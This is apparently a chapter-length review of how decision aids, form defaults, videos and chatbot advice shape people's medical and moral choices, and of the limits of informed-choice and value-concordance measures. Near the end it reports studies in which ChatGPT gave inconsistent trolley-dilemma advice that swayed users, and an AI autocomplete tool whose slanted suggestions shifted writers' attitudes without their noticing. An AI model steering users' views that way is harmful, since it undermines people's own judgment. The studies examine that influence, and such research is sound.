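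*Communicating side effect risks in a tamoxifen prophylaxis decision aid* (Zikmund-Fisher, Ubel and colleagues, 2008) gives a reason to think that pictographs corrected women's understanding instead of frightening them. The study compared total risks, such as "20 in 1,000 without the drug and 25 with it", with added risks, such as "5 more in 1,000" (invented figures). Added risks consistently made side effects seem less likely, but women who saw them only as numbers also knew less about what tamoxifen does. Pictographs significantly improved these women's comprehension.

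Elsewhere in the data too, women who wanted tamoxifen tended to know less about its risks. Across all versions, 13% of women got every question about the risks wrong, compared with 31% of those who said they were likely to take the drug. That group had fewer than 40 women, and they may have paid less attention to the risks because they already wanted tamoxifen, so ignorance may not explain their enthusiasm. A grid of symbols could also alarm people simply because it is vivid, and comprehension scores can't rule that out.

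Researchers can test the effects of order and format without knowing what a woman cares about, as long as they know that some feature of the page should make no difference to her. The same approach works for chatbots. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults and four scenarios, each designed to bring out a known bias. One was the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with a bad plan because they have already spent money or effort on it. Participants got no AI advice, advice they had to click to see, advice shown automatically, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. The team concluded that AI can reduce bias, depending on how the AI is designed and which bias is involved. But a chatbot that helps someone overcome the sunk cost effect could still change what they care about, and a test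 of bias would not detect that.

### Scoring a choice as informed

To assess whether women chose well, Korfage, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2013), in *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, used a standard that psychologists led by Theresa Marteau had developed. On this standard, a choice is informed if the person knows enough about the options and does what fits her own attitude (value concordance).

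By then the website covered a second drug, raloxifene. Women answered four questions about each drug, on whether it makes hormonal symptoms, cataracts, broken bones and breast cancer more likely, less likely or neither. Four correct answers out of eight counted as sufficient knowledge. The researchers then asked each woman to rate, from 1 to 5, how good a choice the drugs were for her and how likely she was to take one in the next year. Three months later they asked what she had decided. Her choice matched her attitude if both fell in the same row of this table.

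| Attitude to taking a drug | Intention that fits | Decision that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (1 or 2) | Unlikely (1 or 2) | Decided against |
| Neutral (3) | Neither (3) | No decision yet |
| Positive (4 or 5) | Likely (4 or 5) | Decided to take one |

Korfage and colleagues added the middle row. Marteau's original rule counts undecided people as uninformed, but a healthy woman loses little by waiting, and someone with mixed feelings about a drug may be right to put off deciding. The researchers acknowledge that being undecided could also mean being torn.

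The analysis covers 585 women who stayed in the trial for three months. Of these, 383 read the website at the start. Another 102 in a standard control group answered the same questions without reading the website. The researchers worried that these questions might prompt women to search the internet, so they added a second control group of 100 women and asked them nothing about the drugs until the three months ended.

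| | Read the website | Control, questioned at the start | Control, questioned only at three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight afterwards** | | | |
| Sufficient knowledge | 62% | 7% | – |
| Negative attitude | 75% | 62% | – |
| Unlikely to take a drug | 85% | 77% | – |
| Informed choice | 53% | 6% | – |
| **At three months** | | | |
| Sufficient knowledge | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| Negative attitude | 75% | 69% | 63% |
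| Decided against a drug | 55% | 34% | 30% |
| Decision fits attitude | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Informed choice | 17% | 12% | 8% |

The rise from 6% to 53% came entirely from knowledge, which the website improved at least for a while. Among women who knew enough, intention matched attitude for 202 of 237 in the website group (85%) and 6 of 7 in the control group (86%). Among all women, regardless of knowledge, the researchers also found no difference between the two groups in how often intention matched attitude (p = 0.78).

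Passing the knowledge test took just four correct answers out of eight, and a woman who guessed at random among the three options would pass about 26% of the time. Only 7% of the control group passed, so many of them presumably had wrong ideas about the drugs or left questions blank. Three months later, the website group passed about as often as they would have by guessing. By then the gap in informed choice had shrunk to a few points, and chance could explain what remained (p = 0.067).

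Whether the website failed depends on how long people need to remember the reasons for a decision. Korfage and colleagues also scored the three-month decisions using what women had known straight after reading, on the theory that people keep the gist of a decision and forget the details. On that scoring, 44% of the website group had made an informed choice, compared with 3% of the standard control group. So either 17% or 44% of the same women's decisions counted as informed, depending on which knowledge score the researchers used.

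Adding raloxifene may have made the test harder to pass. In *Information Overload in Breast Cancer Decision Making*, Fuhrel-Forbis, Ubel and colleagues (2010) compared 623 women who had read about tamoxifen alone with 690 who had read about both drugs. Among those who read about tamoxifen alone, 73% knew how it affects cancer of the womb lining and 69% knew how it affects broken bones, compared with 46% and 43% of those who read about both. Answers about blood clots and cataracts hardly differed. The two groups came from separate studies, so some other difference between them could be responsible. But if the added information is the cause, a more complete aid can lower the number of informed choices by giving people more to remember.

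By three months the website group showed a better fit between decisions and attitudes, 68% against 55% and 54% (p = 0.007). Much of this difference probably arose because the website got more women to reach a decision, rather than because it helped them act on what they felt. In the standard control group, 68 women had a negative attitude and only 35 had decided against a drug. Nobody in either control group had decided to take one, so at least 33 of the women with a negative attitude were undecided, and they account for most of that group's mismatches. Under this scoring rule, a woman with a negative attitude moves from a mismatch to a match when she decides to refuse.

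Asking people about their views at the start of a study can change those views, which would be a problem for any study of advice with a baseline. The second control group provided a way to check for this, because only one of the two control groups had answered questions at the start. Three months later, the two groups differed little in knowledge, decisions or fit. With about 100 women in each, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign of a large one.

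### The same score with very different choices

A newer trial (Crew, Anderson and Arnold, 2026, *Cluster randomized controlled trial of decision support for breast cancer chemoprevention, MiCHOICE*) tested informed choice among women with high-risk breast lesions who were already seeing specialists. These lesions are abnormal areas of tissue that make a later cancer more likely. The researchers randomly assigned 31 clinical sites, not individual patients, either to standard education or to a decision aid called RealRisks plus a tool for the women's doctors.

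Six months later, 35% of women at the sites with the decision aid and 27% at the others had made an informed choice, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.20). At twelve months the figures were 37% and 25% (p = 0.05). The decision aid raised the share of women with an adequate knowledge score, but only from 23% to 33%. Crew and colleagues conclude that it did not increase informed choice. With 287 women in the main analysis, a moderate benefit remains possible, and the twelve-month result suggests one.

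About half the women in MiCHOICE reported starting a drug within a year, 50% with the decision aid and 52% without. In the earlier trial by Korfage and colleagues, only two of the 383 women who read the website had decided to take one at three months. Neither counted as informed, because one didn't know enough and the other had a neutral attitude. Yet the share of informed choices did not differ greatly between the two trials.

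Much of the difference in uptake must come from the patients. Women with high-risk lesions have more to gain from the drugs, and they had a year to start taking them. But most of them were also seeing breast specialists, who may have recommended treatment, and a recommendation could change a woman's attitude along with her decision. The informed-choice score doesn't show whether that happened, because it records that her decision and attitude agree but not who or what made them agree.

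### What the Cochrane review counts

Most trials of decision aids do not go even this far. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with about 108,000 participants. Its best-supported finding, based on 107 of the trials, is that people who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who got usual care.

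The review also covers decisional conflict, which is how uncertain people feel about a decision. A standard questionnaire measures it on a scale from 0 to 100, with separate scores for feeling uninformed and for feeling unclear about one's own values. Decision aids lowered the score for feeling uninformed by about 10 points and the score for unclear values by about 8. Earlier editions of the review had reached similar conclusions. *Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, cites them as grounds for thinking that decision aids bring patients closer to properly informed consent.

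Low decisional conflict is a poor measure for detecting influence. People generally want to feel clear about their values, so a decision aid that helps them do so has done some good. But a woman can feel clear either because she has worked out what she cares about or because she has taken her values from a leaflet. In the statin pilot, people who saw the most persuasive statistic were about as confident as everyone else. A very one-sided advisor might even leave people with less decisional conflict than a balanced one, since people who hear only one side have less to be torn about.

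Only 21 of the 209 trials reported whether people made informed choices that matched their values. In those trials, people who had used a decision aid were about 1.75 times as likely as others to make such a choice (confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). This result is encouraging, but the reviewers are less certain of it than of the result on knowledge. When a trial includes a knowledge threshold in its score, as Korfage and colleagues did, the ratio can also rise substantially because more people pass the threshold, even if their choices match their values no better.

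Some researchers measure the match on its own. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial describes another trial by Carling's group, in which 1,760 people imagined having a sore throat and decided whether to see a doctor for antibiotics. They saw one of four graphs or no information. Bar graphs showing how long symptoms last led to the decisions most consistent with people's values. The statin trials had tested for a difference in concordance between formats and not found one, but this trial did, so the measure can at least distinguish a confusing presentation from a clear one.

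### When the attitude moves along with the choice

Concordance fails as a measure of influence when advice changes the attitude as well as the choice. In a hypothetical trial, 200 women consider a preventive drug, and all of them pass the knowledge test. Half get no advice, and half talk to an advisor who dwells on how unnatural it is to take pills when you are well. At the start, 50 women in each group like the idea of taking the drug. The advisor turns 30 of the 50 in the advised group against it. In both groups, nine women in ten then choose in line with their current attitude, so concordance is the same.

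| | No advice | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Like the drug at baseline | 50 | 50 |
| Like the drug afterwards | 50 | 20 |
| Choose the drug | 50 | 26 |
| Choice fits attitude afterwards | 90 | 90 |
| Choice fits attitude at baseline | 90 | 66 |

The advisor has nearly halved the number of women who choose the drug, but concordance is 90% in both groups. Because all the women know enough, those concordant choices count as informed. The women would probably report little conflict about their decisions. A researcher who relied on these scores would judge the advisor harmless.

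Something like this happened on a small scale in the trial by Korfage and colleagues. Right after reading the website, 75% of women had a negative attitude to the drugs, compared with 62% of the control group (p = 0.002 for the overall distribution of attitudes). Intentions shifted the same way, with 85% unlikely to take a drug, compared with 77% of the control group. Because attitudes and intentions shifted together, the fit between them stayed the same. We can see the change in attitudes only because the researchers also reported attitudes separately for each group.

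This doesn't make the website manipulative. A woman's attitude to a drug depends on what she believes about it as well as on what she cares about. Women who learn that tamoxifen can cause cataracts and hormonal symptoms have good reason to like it less, and the website group had learned much more than the control group. The share with a positive attitude also rose slightly, from 3% to 6%, while the neutral share fell from 35% to 19%. That looks more like women making up their minds, mostly against the drugs, than like the website moving everyone in the same direction. A correction is the most likely explanation, but nobody measured the women's value weights, so a value shift remains possible.

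One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to compare choices with the attitudes people had before the advice. In the invented trial this exposes the advisor, because the match drops from 90 to 66. But it would also count against an advisor who gave people relevant information. If the 30 women had changed their minds because they learned from the advisor that the drug was unsuitable for people with their medical history, the numbers in the table would be exactly the same.

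Ruth's case shows why this matters for moral advice. Suppose the chatbot persuades her that her mother's wishes count for more than she had thought, and she keeps her mother at home. Her decision fits her attitude, but it would fit just as well if the chatbot had persuaded her that those wishes count for less and she had moved her mother into care.

A finer measure would ask people to rate each consideration separately, as the statin trials did, instead of rating their attitude to the option as a whole. O'Connor's *Sample Tool* (1999) offers a worksheet on which women deciding about tamoxifen rate such considerations from 0 to 10. If a woman's ratings stay the same while her attitude to tamoxifen changes, the change probably came from new beliefs.

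On one worksheet item, the woman rates how important "the benefit (pro) of lowering your risk of breast cancer by taking tamoxifen" is to her. If she learns that the drug would prevent breast cancer in only 12 or 13 of 1,000 women like her, she might reasonably lower her rating, even though she fears the disease as much as ever. It would be better to ask her, before and after the advice, how bad it would be for her to get breast cancer, because learning how well the drug works gives her no reason to change that answer.

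## Defaults and videos in end-of-life choices

Most of the choices in the statin and tamoxifen trials concerned an illness that might never come. Ruth's choice is closer to decisions about how long doctors should keep a dying person alive and how much suffering the extra time is worth. One might expect people to hold firm views on such questions, which the layout of a form or two minutes of film would not easily change.

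In the United States, patients can record their wishes in an advance directive, a legal document that guides doctors and relatives once the patient can no longer decide. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) used real directives to test for a default effect, a change in people's choices caused by which option applies if they do nothing.

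### Three versions of one legal form

The researchers recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least 50 and had lung cancer or another incurable disease of the chest. They randomly gave each patient one of three directives. The first had comfort already marked as the overall goal and five treatments, including feeding tubes and resuscitation, marked as declined. The second had longer life marked as the goal and all five treatments marked as accepted. The third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out any default and initial a different option.

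*A Randomized Trial of Default Options in Advance Directives*, an early summary of the trial, gives the wording of the two goals. One put comfort first "even if that means not living as long", and the other put longer life first "even if that means I may have more pain and suffering". Each goal was therefore worded to include its drawback, and patients had to decide which drawback they would rather accept.

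Halpern later led a larger trial of the same three kinds of form, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), with 492 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. About three-quarters of them had cancer. The table covers patients who returned a completed directive, 94 in the first trial and 264 in the second.

| | Comfort preselected | Nothing preselected | Life extension preselected |
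|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort, 2013 | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Refused a feeding tube, 2013 | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| Refused resuscitation, 2013 | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| Chose comfort, 2020 | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

The remaining patients either chose longer life or named no overall goal. In the first trial, Halpern and colleagues counted these two groups together, because hospitals usually try to extend life unless the patient has a directive to the contrary.

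We can roughly estimate from the first row how many patients had a firm view. Suppose the three groups were alike, and no default made anyone less likely to choose the option it preselected. Then 43% of patients would choose comfort whichever form they received, and 23% would not choose it on any form. For the other 34%, the choice would depend on the form. The same calculation puts this last group at 26% in the larger trial. Part of the first trial's 34% may be an order effect, since its forms listed the preselected goal first.

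Defaults also matter where fewer people want comfort care. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar experiment with cancer patients in China. When the form preselected life extension, 66.0% chose it, compared with 32.6% when the form preselected comfort.

In the larger American trial, the researchers followed patients for a median of 18 months, mainly to check that the defaults did not reduce the days patients spent alive and out of hospital. They found no such reduction. The median was 554 days with the comfort default, 486 with the blank form and 550 with the life-extension default. The groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions, the cost of hospital care or decisional conflict.

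The absence of clinical effects is less surprising when we count patients who never returned a directive. Across everyone in the analysis, 34% of the comfort-default group and 22% of the life-extension group had asked for comfort care. Even if doctors followed every directive, a difference of 12 percentage points in written requests would be unlikely to change average outcomes much.

### Telling people and letting them revise

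In the first trial, Halpern and colleagues added a debrief-and-revise test, which records whether people change their choice after being told how they were influenced. After each patient returned a directive, an investigator phoned to explain what defaults are and how the patient's form differed from the others. The investigator then read the patient's choices back and asked whether the patient wanted to change any.

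None of the 95 patients who had returned directives changed their choices about care. Two decided to reconsider, but one only named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form.

The patients may have found the result acceptable. A patient who left the X beside comfort might still think comfort a sensible goal after learning why it was already marked. Two months later, average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

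Halpern and colleagues prefer the explanation that many patients had no settled preference and kept the default option. If people construct preferences only when asked, as many psychologists think, a patient has no ready answer about feeding tubes. She may form one from a remark by her doctor, a memory of her father's last week and the box that somebody has already ticked. Choices about dying are especially likely to work this way, because people seldom make them and rarely find out whether an earlier choice served them well.

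Both explanations predict that few patients will revise, so the test can't distinguish between them. A second form with the opposite option preselected might have. Patients who had come to endorse comfort care would cross out the new default, while patients with no settled preference would tend to follow it. This would be hard to defend with legally binding directives, but researchers could try it with hypothetical ones.

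The test was also weaker than "none of 95" suggests, because the defaults changed the overall goals of only about ten patients, and the others had little reason to revise. The published percentages imply that 26 patients returned the comfort form and 35 returned the life-extension form. If 61% of each group had chosen comfort, as patients with the blank form did, that would have been about 16 and 21 patients. The actual numbers were 20 and 15. If each of the ten affected patients had a one in five chance of changing their goal after a debrief, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of them did. Revising also took effort, since a valid directive needed two witnesses or a notary.

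Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, made revision easier. They asked Carnegie Mellon graduates and *New York Times* readers to complete a hypothetical directive with either comfort or life extension preselected. Some participants learned about the defaults before completing the form and others afterwards. Everyone also learned that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to take the preselected answer as a recommendation. They all then completed the directive again on a form with no defaults, so changing an answer took hardly more effort than repeating it.

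Among people who learned about the defaults afterwards, the average share choosing comfort across five treatments was 46.9% with the comfort default and 30.2% with the life-extension default on the first form. When they chose again on a blank form after the explanation, the shares were 47.3% and 36.3%, so about two-thirds of the gap remained. Warning people beforehand didn't remove the effect either, with shares of 50.7% and 41.2% on the first form.

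The defaults had no clear effect on which overall goal these people chose. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they got, perhaps because they already knew what they wanted in general but had never thought about dialysis. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their highly educated participants had firmer views about the overall goal than Halpern's patients did.

They offer three explanations for the gap that remained on the blank form. People may have wanted to be consistent, or they may not have bothered to think again. The default may also have led them to think of reasons in its favour, and so changed how they saw the choice. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* bears on the second explanation. In that trial, hospital patients whom researchers encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices about life support as patients who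 had to answer intuitively. More thought does not reliably change people's answers, although it may have a different effect when they are reconsidering a default.

*Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden* (Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,706 people played either a patient or the patient's spouse. The patients completed directives with or without comfort care as the default. Both partners then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The default made patients more likely to request comfort care, but it also lowered confidence in those choices and made both partners more likely to override them later (odds ratio 1.3, confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). Overriding increased only when the patient had gone along with the default.

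This pattern fits the view that some people keep a default without caring much about it. It may also help explain why Halpern's forms changed what patients wrote but not what happened to them. But the spouses knew about the default and may have discounted the patient's choice because of it. Cloughesy and colleagues' participants were also imagining a crisis, and people might behave differently in a real one.

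### Hearing about dementia and seeing it

A video's influence is harder to classify than a default's, because a video can add a great deal of information about the illness and a default adds none. Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, asked 200 people aged 65 or over at clinics in Boston what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia, the final stage of the illness that Ruth's mother has.

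An interviewer read everyone the same description of advanced dementia, which said that it is incurable and that people who have it can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 randomly chosen people watched a two-minute video of a woman with advanced dementia. It showed her not responding when people tried to talk to her, being pushed in a wheelchair and being fed pureed food.

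Participants then chose among three goals. Life-prolonging care included everything a modern hospital can offer. Limited care allowed hospital admission and antibiotics but ruled out resuscitation and intensive care. Comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms.

| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
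| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their preference within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The video raised the share choosing comfort by 22 percentage points (confidence interval 11 to 34). Viewers also averaged 4.5 out of 5 on a short knowledge test afterwards, compared with 3.8 for the other group. But the video's soundtrack repeated the description, so viewers heard the facts twice, and some of their advantage on the test may have come from repetition rather than the pictures.

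Volandes and colleagues think the video group's more stable preferences suggest "a more accurate reflection of patients' values and wishes". The changes among people who heard only the description complicate this interpretation, because most were toward comfort care, the option viewers had favored on the first day. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that comfort care made up 86% of the new preferences in the description-only group. That is about 23 of the 27 people who changed their minds, enough to bring the group's share choosing comfort care to roughly the video group's level.

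Perhaps the video showed people at once what others worked out over six weeks. Or the follow-up calls may have influenced the answers. Volandes had filmed and edited the video, and he made all the calls himself, knowing who had watched it.

### Information or emotion

The blog post *Use of Video in End of Life Decision-Making* (2014) argues that such videos may lead viewers to choose comfort care by upsetting them. Viewers' higher test scores don't rule this out, according to the post, because emotion helps people remember facts. Advertisers rely on this when they pair an emotional image with a claim about a product.

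The post quotes the published defence from a related trial, in which patients with brain cancer heard a description of possible goals of care and some also saw a video. The effect was much larger in this trial: according to *Shared decision-making interventions in neuro-oncology practice*, 21 of the 23 patients who saw the video wanted comfort care, compared with 6 of the 27 who heard only the description. The researchers acknowledged that an emotional response could have influenced preferences, but said that numerous specialists and ethicists had checked the video for bias. They were also reassured that viewers had said they were comfortable watching it.

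Volandes gave a similar answer to Klein, in *Using Videos to Help Patients Plan End-of-Life Care*. Up to 50 experts review the videos about each condition, and his team avoids graphic images where it can, using a dummy to demonstrate resuscitation. "Our goal is not to scare people," he said. He added that more than 90% of viewers would recommend the videos and that some still ask for every treatment.

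These replies don't settle the matter. A scene can be accurate and still move people, as the blog post points out. Viewers' approval is weak evidence too, since participants in the statin pilot liked the most persuasive statistic best. But an emotional response can be a correction rather than a distortion, because someone shaken by the video may have understood for the first time what the words "unable to communicate" mean.

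A German experiment shows how much the choice of scenes in a video matters. For *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) cut two films from one documentary about an elderly woman with dementia. One showed tasks she could no longer manage and relatives describing what she had lost, while the other showed her doing things she still could. Before and after watching one of the films, 185 women were asked to imagine having advanced dementia and rate how willing they would be to accept treatment in five emergencies.

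Women who saw the film about remaining abilities were afterwards more willing to accept life-saving treatment (d = 0.45, confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74). The difference was clear for antibiotics against pneumonia and surgery on a dangerous artery, both of which could restore physical health, but not for the other three treatments, including long-term artificial feeding in a coma. No group answered again without seeing a film, so the results don't show which film changed people's answers more. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

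Both films used real footage of the same woman, yet they led to different choices. The Boston video showed three things its subject could not do. Experts could confirm that each was typical of advanced dementia without considering what viewers would have chosen if they had seen her enjoy a meal or a song.

Volandes and colleagues could have separated the effect of information from that of emotion by adding a third group that heard the description and went over it until its members knew as much as the viewers. If that group had chosen comfort care as often as the viewers, knowledge would have been enough to explain the video's effect. The test would have needed better questions, because its five true-or-false items covered abilities but not what people imagined life with dementia to be like, such as how often a person in that state seems content or distressed. Comparing only the people in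 the existing groups who scored five out of five would work less well, since those who learned everything from one reading probably differ from those who needed the video.

If equally informed groups had still differed in their preferences, the next step would have been to measure emotion directly and show some people a second accurate film of the same patient. If preferences changed with the choice of scenes, that would suggest steering. Participants could also have rated, before and after, how much they cared about living longer and about avoiding suffering, to show whether the weight they gave each value had changed.

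### Stable answers and settled values

Halpern concludes in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020) that seriously ill patients' choices "do not necessarily reflect deep-seated, well-ordered values". His trials support that conclusion for the quarter to a third of patients whose choice depended on the form. The form's layout influenced these patients even though the decision was serious, so researchers can't assume that Ruth would resist a chatbot's influence just because her mother's last years are at stake. Many other patients did resist the form's influence, including the 43% in the first trial who chose comfort when longer life was preselected.

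A lasting answer also doesn't show that someone held the underlying value all along. Before the Boston participants heard the description, nobody asked them which care they wanted. Viewers who gave the same answer six weeks later may have recognised what they had always cared about, or they may have formed a view while watching and kept it. Their choices would show high value concordance in both cases, and researchers who follow up two weeks after a chatbot conversation can't tell these cases apart either.

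Researchers could learn more by asking the question twice before any advice, with a different option preselected each time. Someone who gives the same answer both times probably has a settled preference that advice could shift. Someone who accepts both defaults has probably not made up their mind, and if that person gives a firm answer after talking to a chatbot, the conversation may have helped create a preference.

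## Single pieces of chatbot advice on trolley dilemmas

Research on AI moral advice began with the trolley dilemma, which almost nobody faces in real life. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers in Germany and Denmark asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times, in different words and always in a new conversation. Some replies supported the sacrifice and others opposed it.

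In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) then tested whether people's judgments would follow whichever reply they read. They used two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, also called the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, tend to accept both sacrifices. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger.

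Participants were recruited online in the United States. Each read one dilemma and one of six ChatGPT replies, three for the sacrifice and three against it. Half were told that the reply came from ChatGPT, and the rest were told that the same text came from "a moral advisor". Everyone then judged whether the sacrifice was right. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports the results for the bridge dilemma.

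| Judged it right to push the stranger | Advice from "a moral advisor" | Advice from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| After advice for the sacrifice | 72% | 63% |
| After advice against it | 17% | 25% |
| Gap (points) | 55 | 38 |

The advice changed which answer the majority gave. It had a smaller effect in the switch dilemma. If the groups there were of similar size, the published test statistics imply a gap between them of roughly 25 percentage points, whichever source the researchers named for the advice.

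Krügel and colleagues conclude that naming ChatGPT as the source of the advice made almost no difference. That is fair for the switch dilemma (p = 0.62), but in the bridge dilemma it cut the gap by 17 points (p = 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The label may well have made people somewhat warier of advice to push a stranger to his death.

### Who stayed in the analysis, and who was missing

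The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, leaving out everyone who could not correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results, but it could still have exaggerated the effect.

Suppose the advice has no influence, and half of people approve of the sacrifice whatever they read. Everyone who agrees with the advice remembers it correctly, but half of those who disagree misremember it as matching their own view and are excluded. Of 100 people who read advice for the sacrifice, 50 who approve and 25 who disapprove remain, so approval is two-thirds. Of 100 who read advice against it, 25 who approve and 50 who disapprove remain, so approval is one-third. The exclusions alone produce this 33-point gap.

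The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice for the sacrifice moved people, the advice against it did, or both. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a no-advice comparison in Japan. Of 111 people who got no advice, 50.5% thought it right to divert the trolley and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger. In a second survey, 1,814 people each received advice on one of four questions, including the two trolley dilemmas. Advice in either direction moved judgments about diverting the trolley, but it had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the stranger (p = 0.31), where the American experiment had found its largest effect.

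With about 113 people in each group, Ikeda would have been unlikely to miss a gap of 38 points. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not overcome the strong negative feelings the bridge arouses, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant. The American figures may also be inflated, since a memory check removed most of the American sample and Ikeda reports no such check. Ikeda's comparison has a weakness too, because the people without advice came from an earlier survey rather than random assignment. Still, his result for the switch makes it hard to attribute the influence of the advice to exclusions alone.

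### Asking people what they would have thought

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. The researchers used these replies to infer what each person believed they would have judged without the advice.

Because the advice was randomly assigned, people who had read opposite advice should have given the same average answers about how they would have judged without it, if everyone could accurately subtract its influence. Instead, in both dilemmas and with either source, people who had read advice for the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have approved of it anyway. The gap was clearly smaller in these imagined judgments than in the real ones only in the bridge dilemma with the "moral advisor", so people recognised some of the influence there and little or none elsewhere.

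The same answers show very little about any one person. If advice never turns anyone against the view it supports, the ChatGPT column of the table implies that 25 people in 100 would approve of pushing the stranger whichever advice they read, 37 would disapprove whichever they read, and 38 would agree with whichever they read. Among the 63 who approve after reading advice in favour, 25 would be right to say that the advice made no difference. Some of the other 38 may be right too, because they might have approved without any advice and changed their minds only if they had read the opposing reply. All 63 could tell the researchers that the advice made no difference, and the data would not show who was mistaken.

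Participants might answer wrongly because they have just committed to a judgment and may not want to admit that a chatbot supplied it. They may also have no earlier view to remember, since most had probably not been thinking about trolley dilemmas before the study. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Participants thought of themselves as harder to influence than their peers, but this doesn't establish how much they or their peers were influenced.

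Ikeda tried to find out who is most susceptible to advice, counting people as influenced if they said they would have answered differently without it. By that measure, people who generally fear making wrong decisions were more susceptible to advice from both ChatGPT and experts, while trust in AI made no difference. But people who worry about being wrong may just be more willing to admit they were influenced. A baseline of answers given without advice would have avoided this problem.

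### Whether a warning helps

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether warning people about an AI's bias reduces its influence on them. The 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggested wording favoured one side. Afterwards, they reported attitudes closer to that side, and most had not noticed that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the shift.

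These experiments make it less likely that a blunter warning would work better than the label in the trolley experiment, which said only that ChatGPT was a chatbot. In the trial of hypothetical advance directives, too, a warning about the default left much of its effect in place. Someone who learns that a text is slanted still doesn't know how far it has moved them, so they don't know how much to correct. But unlike people reading advice, participants in the writing task partly composed the biased text themselves, which may make its position feel more like their own.

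### Whether the argument matters

ChatGPT's replies in the first experiment contained both a recommendation and an argument for it. To separate the two, Krügel and colleagues ran a follow-up in which they randomly assigned 1,269 people to read advice on the bridge dilemma either with a short justification or as a bare recommendation. They again named either ChatGPT or a moral advisor as the source. People followed the bare recommendation as readily as the justified one, whichever source was named. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who doesn't want to choose between one death and five can follow the advice whether or not it comes with an argument.

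Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied more ordinary problems. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. British participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. In the first study, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

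In their third study, 663 people answered a dilemma, chatted with an AI advisor about other problems and then read its advice on the original dilemma. The advice always favoured the selfish option, but the reasons varied. One group read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

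Answers became about 7 points more selfish after the recommendation without reasons and, based on the published averages, about 10 points more selfish after the one with sensible reasons. The advice with absurd reasons backfired, and answers became about 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues found no reliable difference between sensible reasons and none, but their results don't rule one out. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7 points for the extra effect of sensible reasons. An extra 7 points would roughly double the effect of the advice.

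The two teams therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that a recommendation without reasons was enough to change judgments, and only Landes and colleagues tested reasons that discredit the advice. They propose that people check whether a reply seems good enough and go along with it if nothing looks wrong. Their second study supports this. Some participants first used a version of the advisor that gave useless answers, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants for a group project whose members weren't doing their share. These participants trusted the advisor far less than others trusted the competent version, but when it gave a sensible reply about the dilemma, it influenced them about as much.

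However, absurd reasons are an extreme case, because a reader who finds fortune-telling squirrels in a reply can tell that the system is malfunctioning. Neither team tried the harder and more realistic test of an argument that reads well but contains a serious flaw. Reasons might also be useful in a less familiar dilemma. Anyone can see that five lives are more than one, or that $300 is more than $200, so printing the argument adds little. Ruth might react differently to a reason she had overlooked, such as how nursing her mother would affect her own health.

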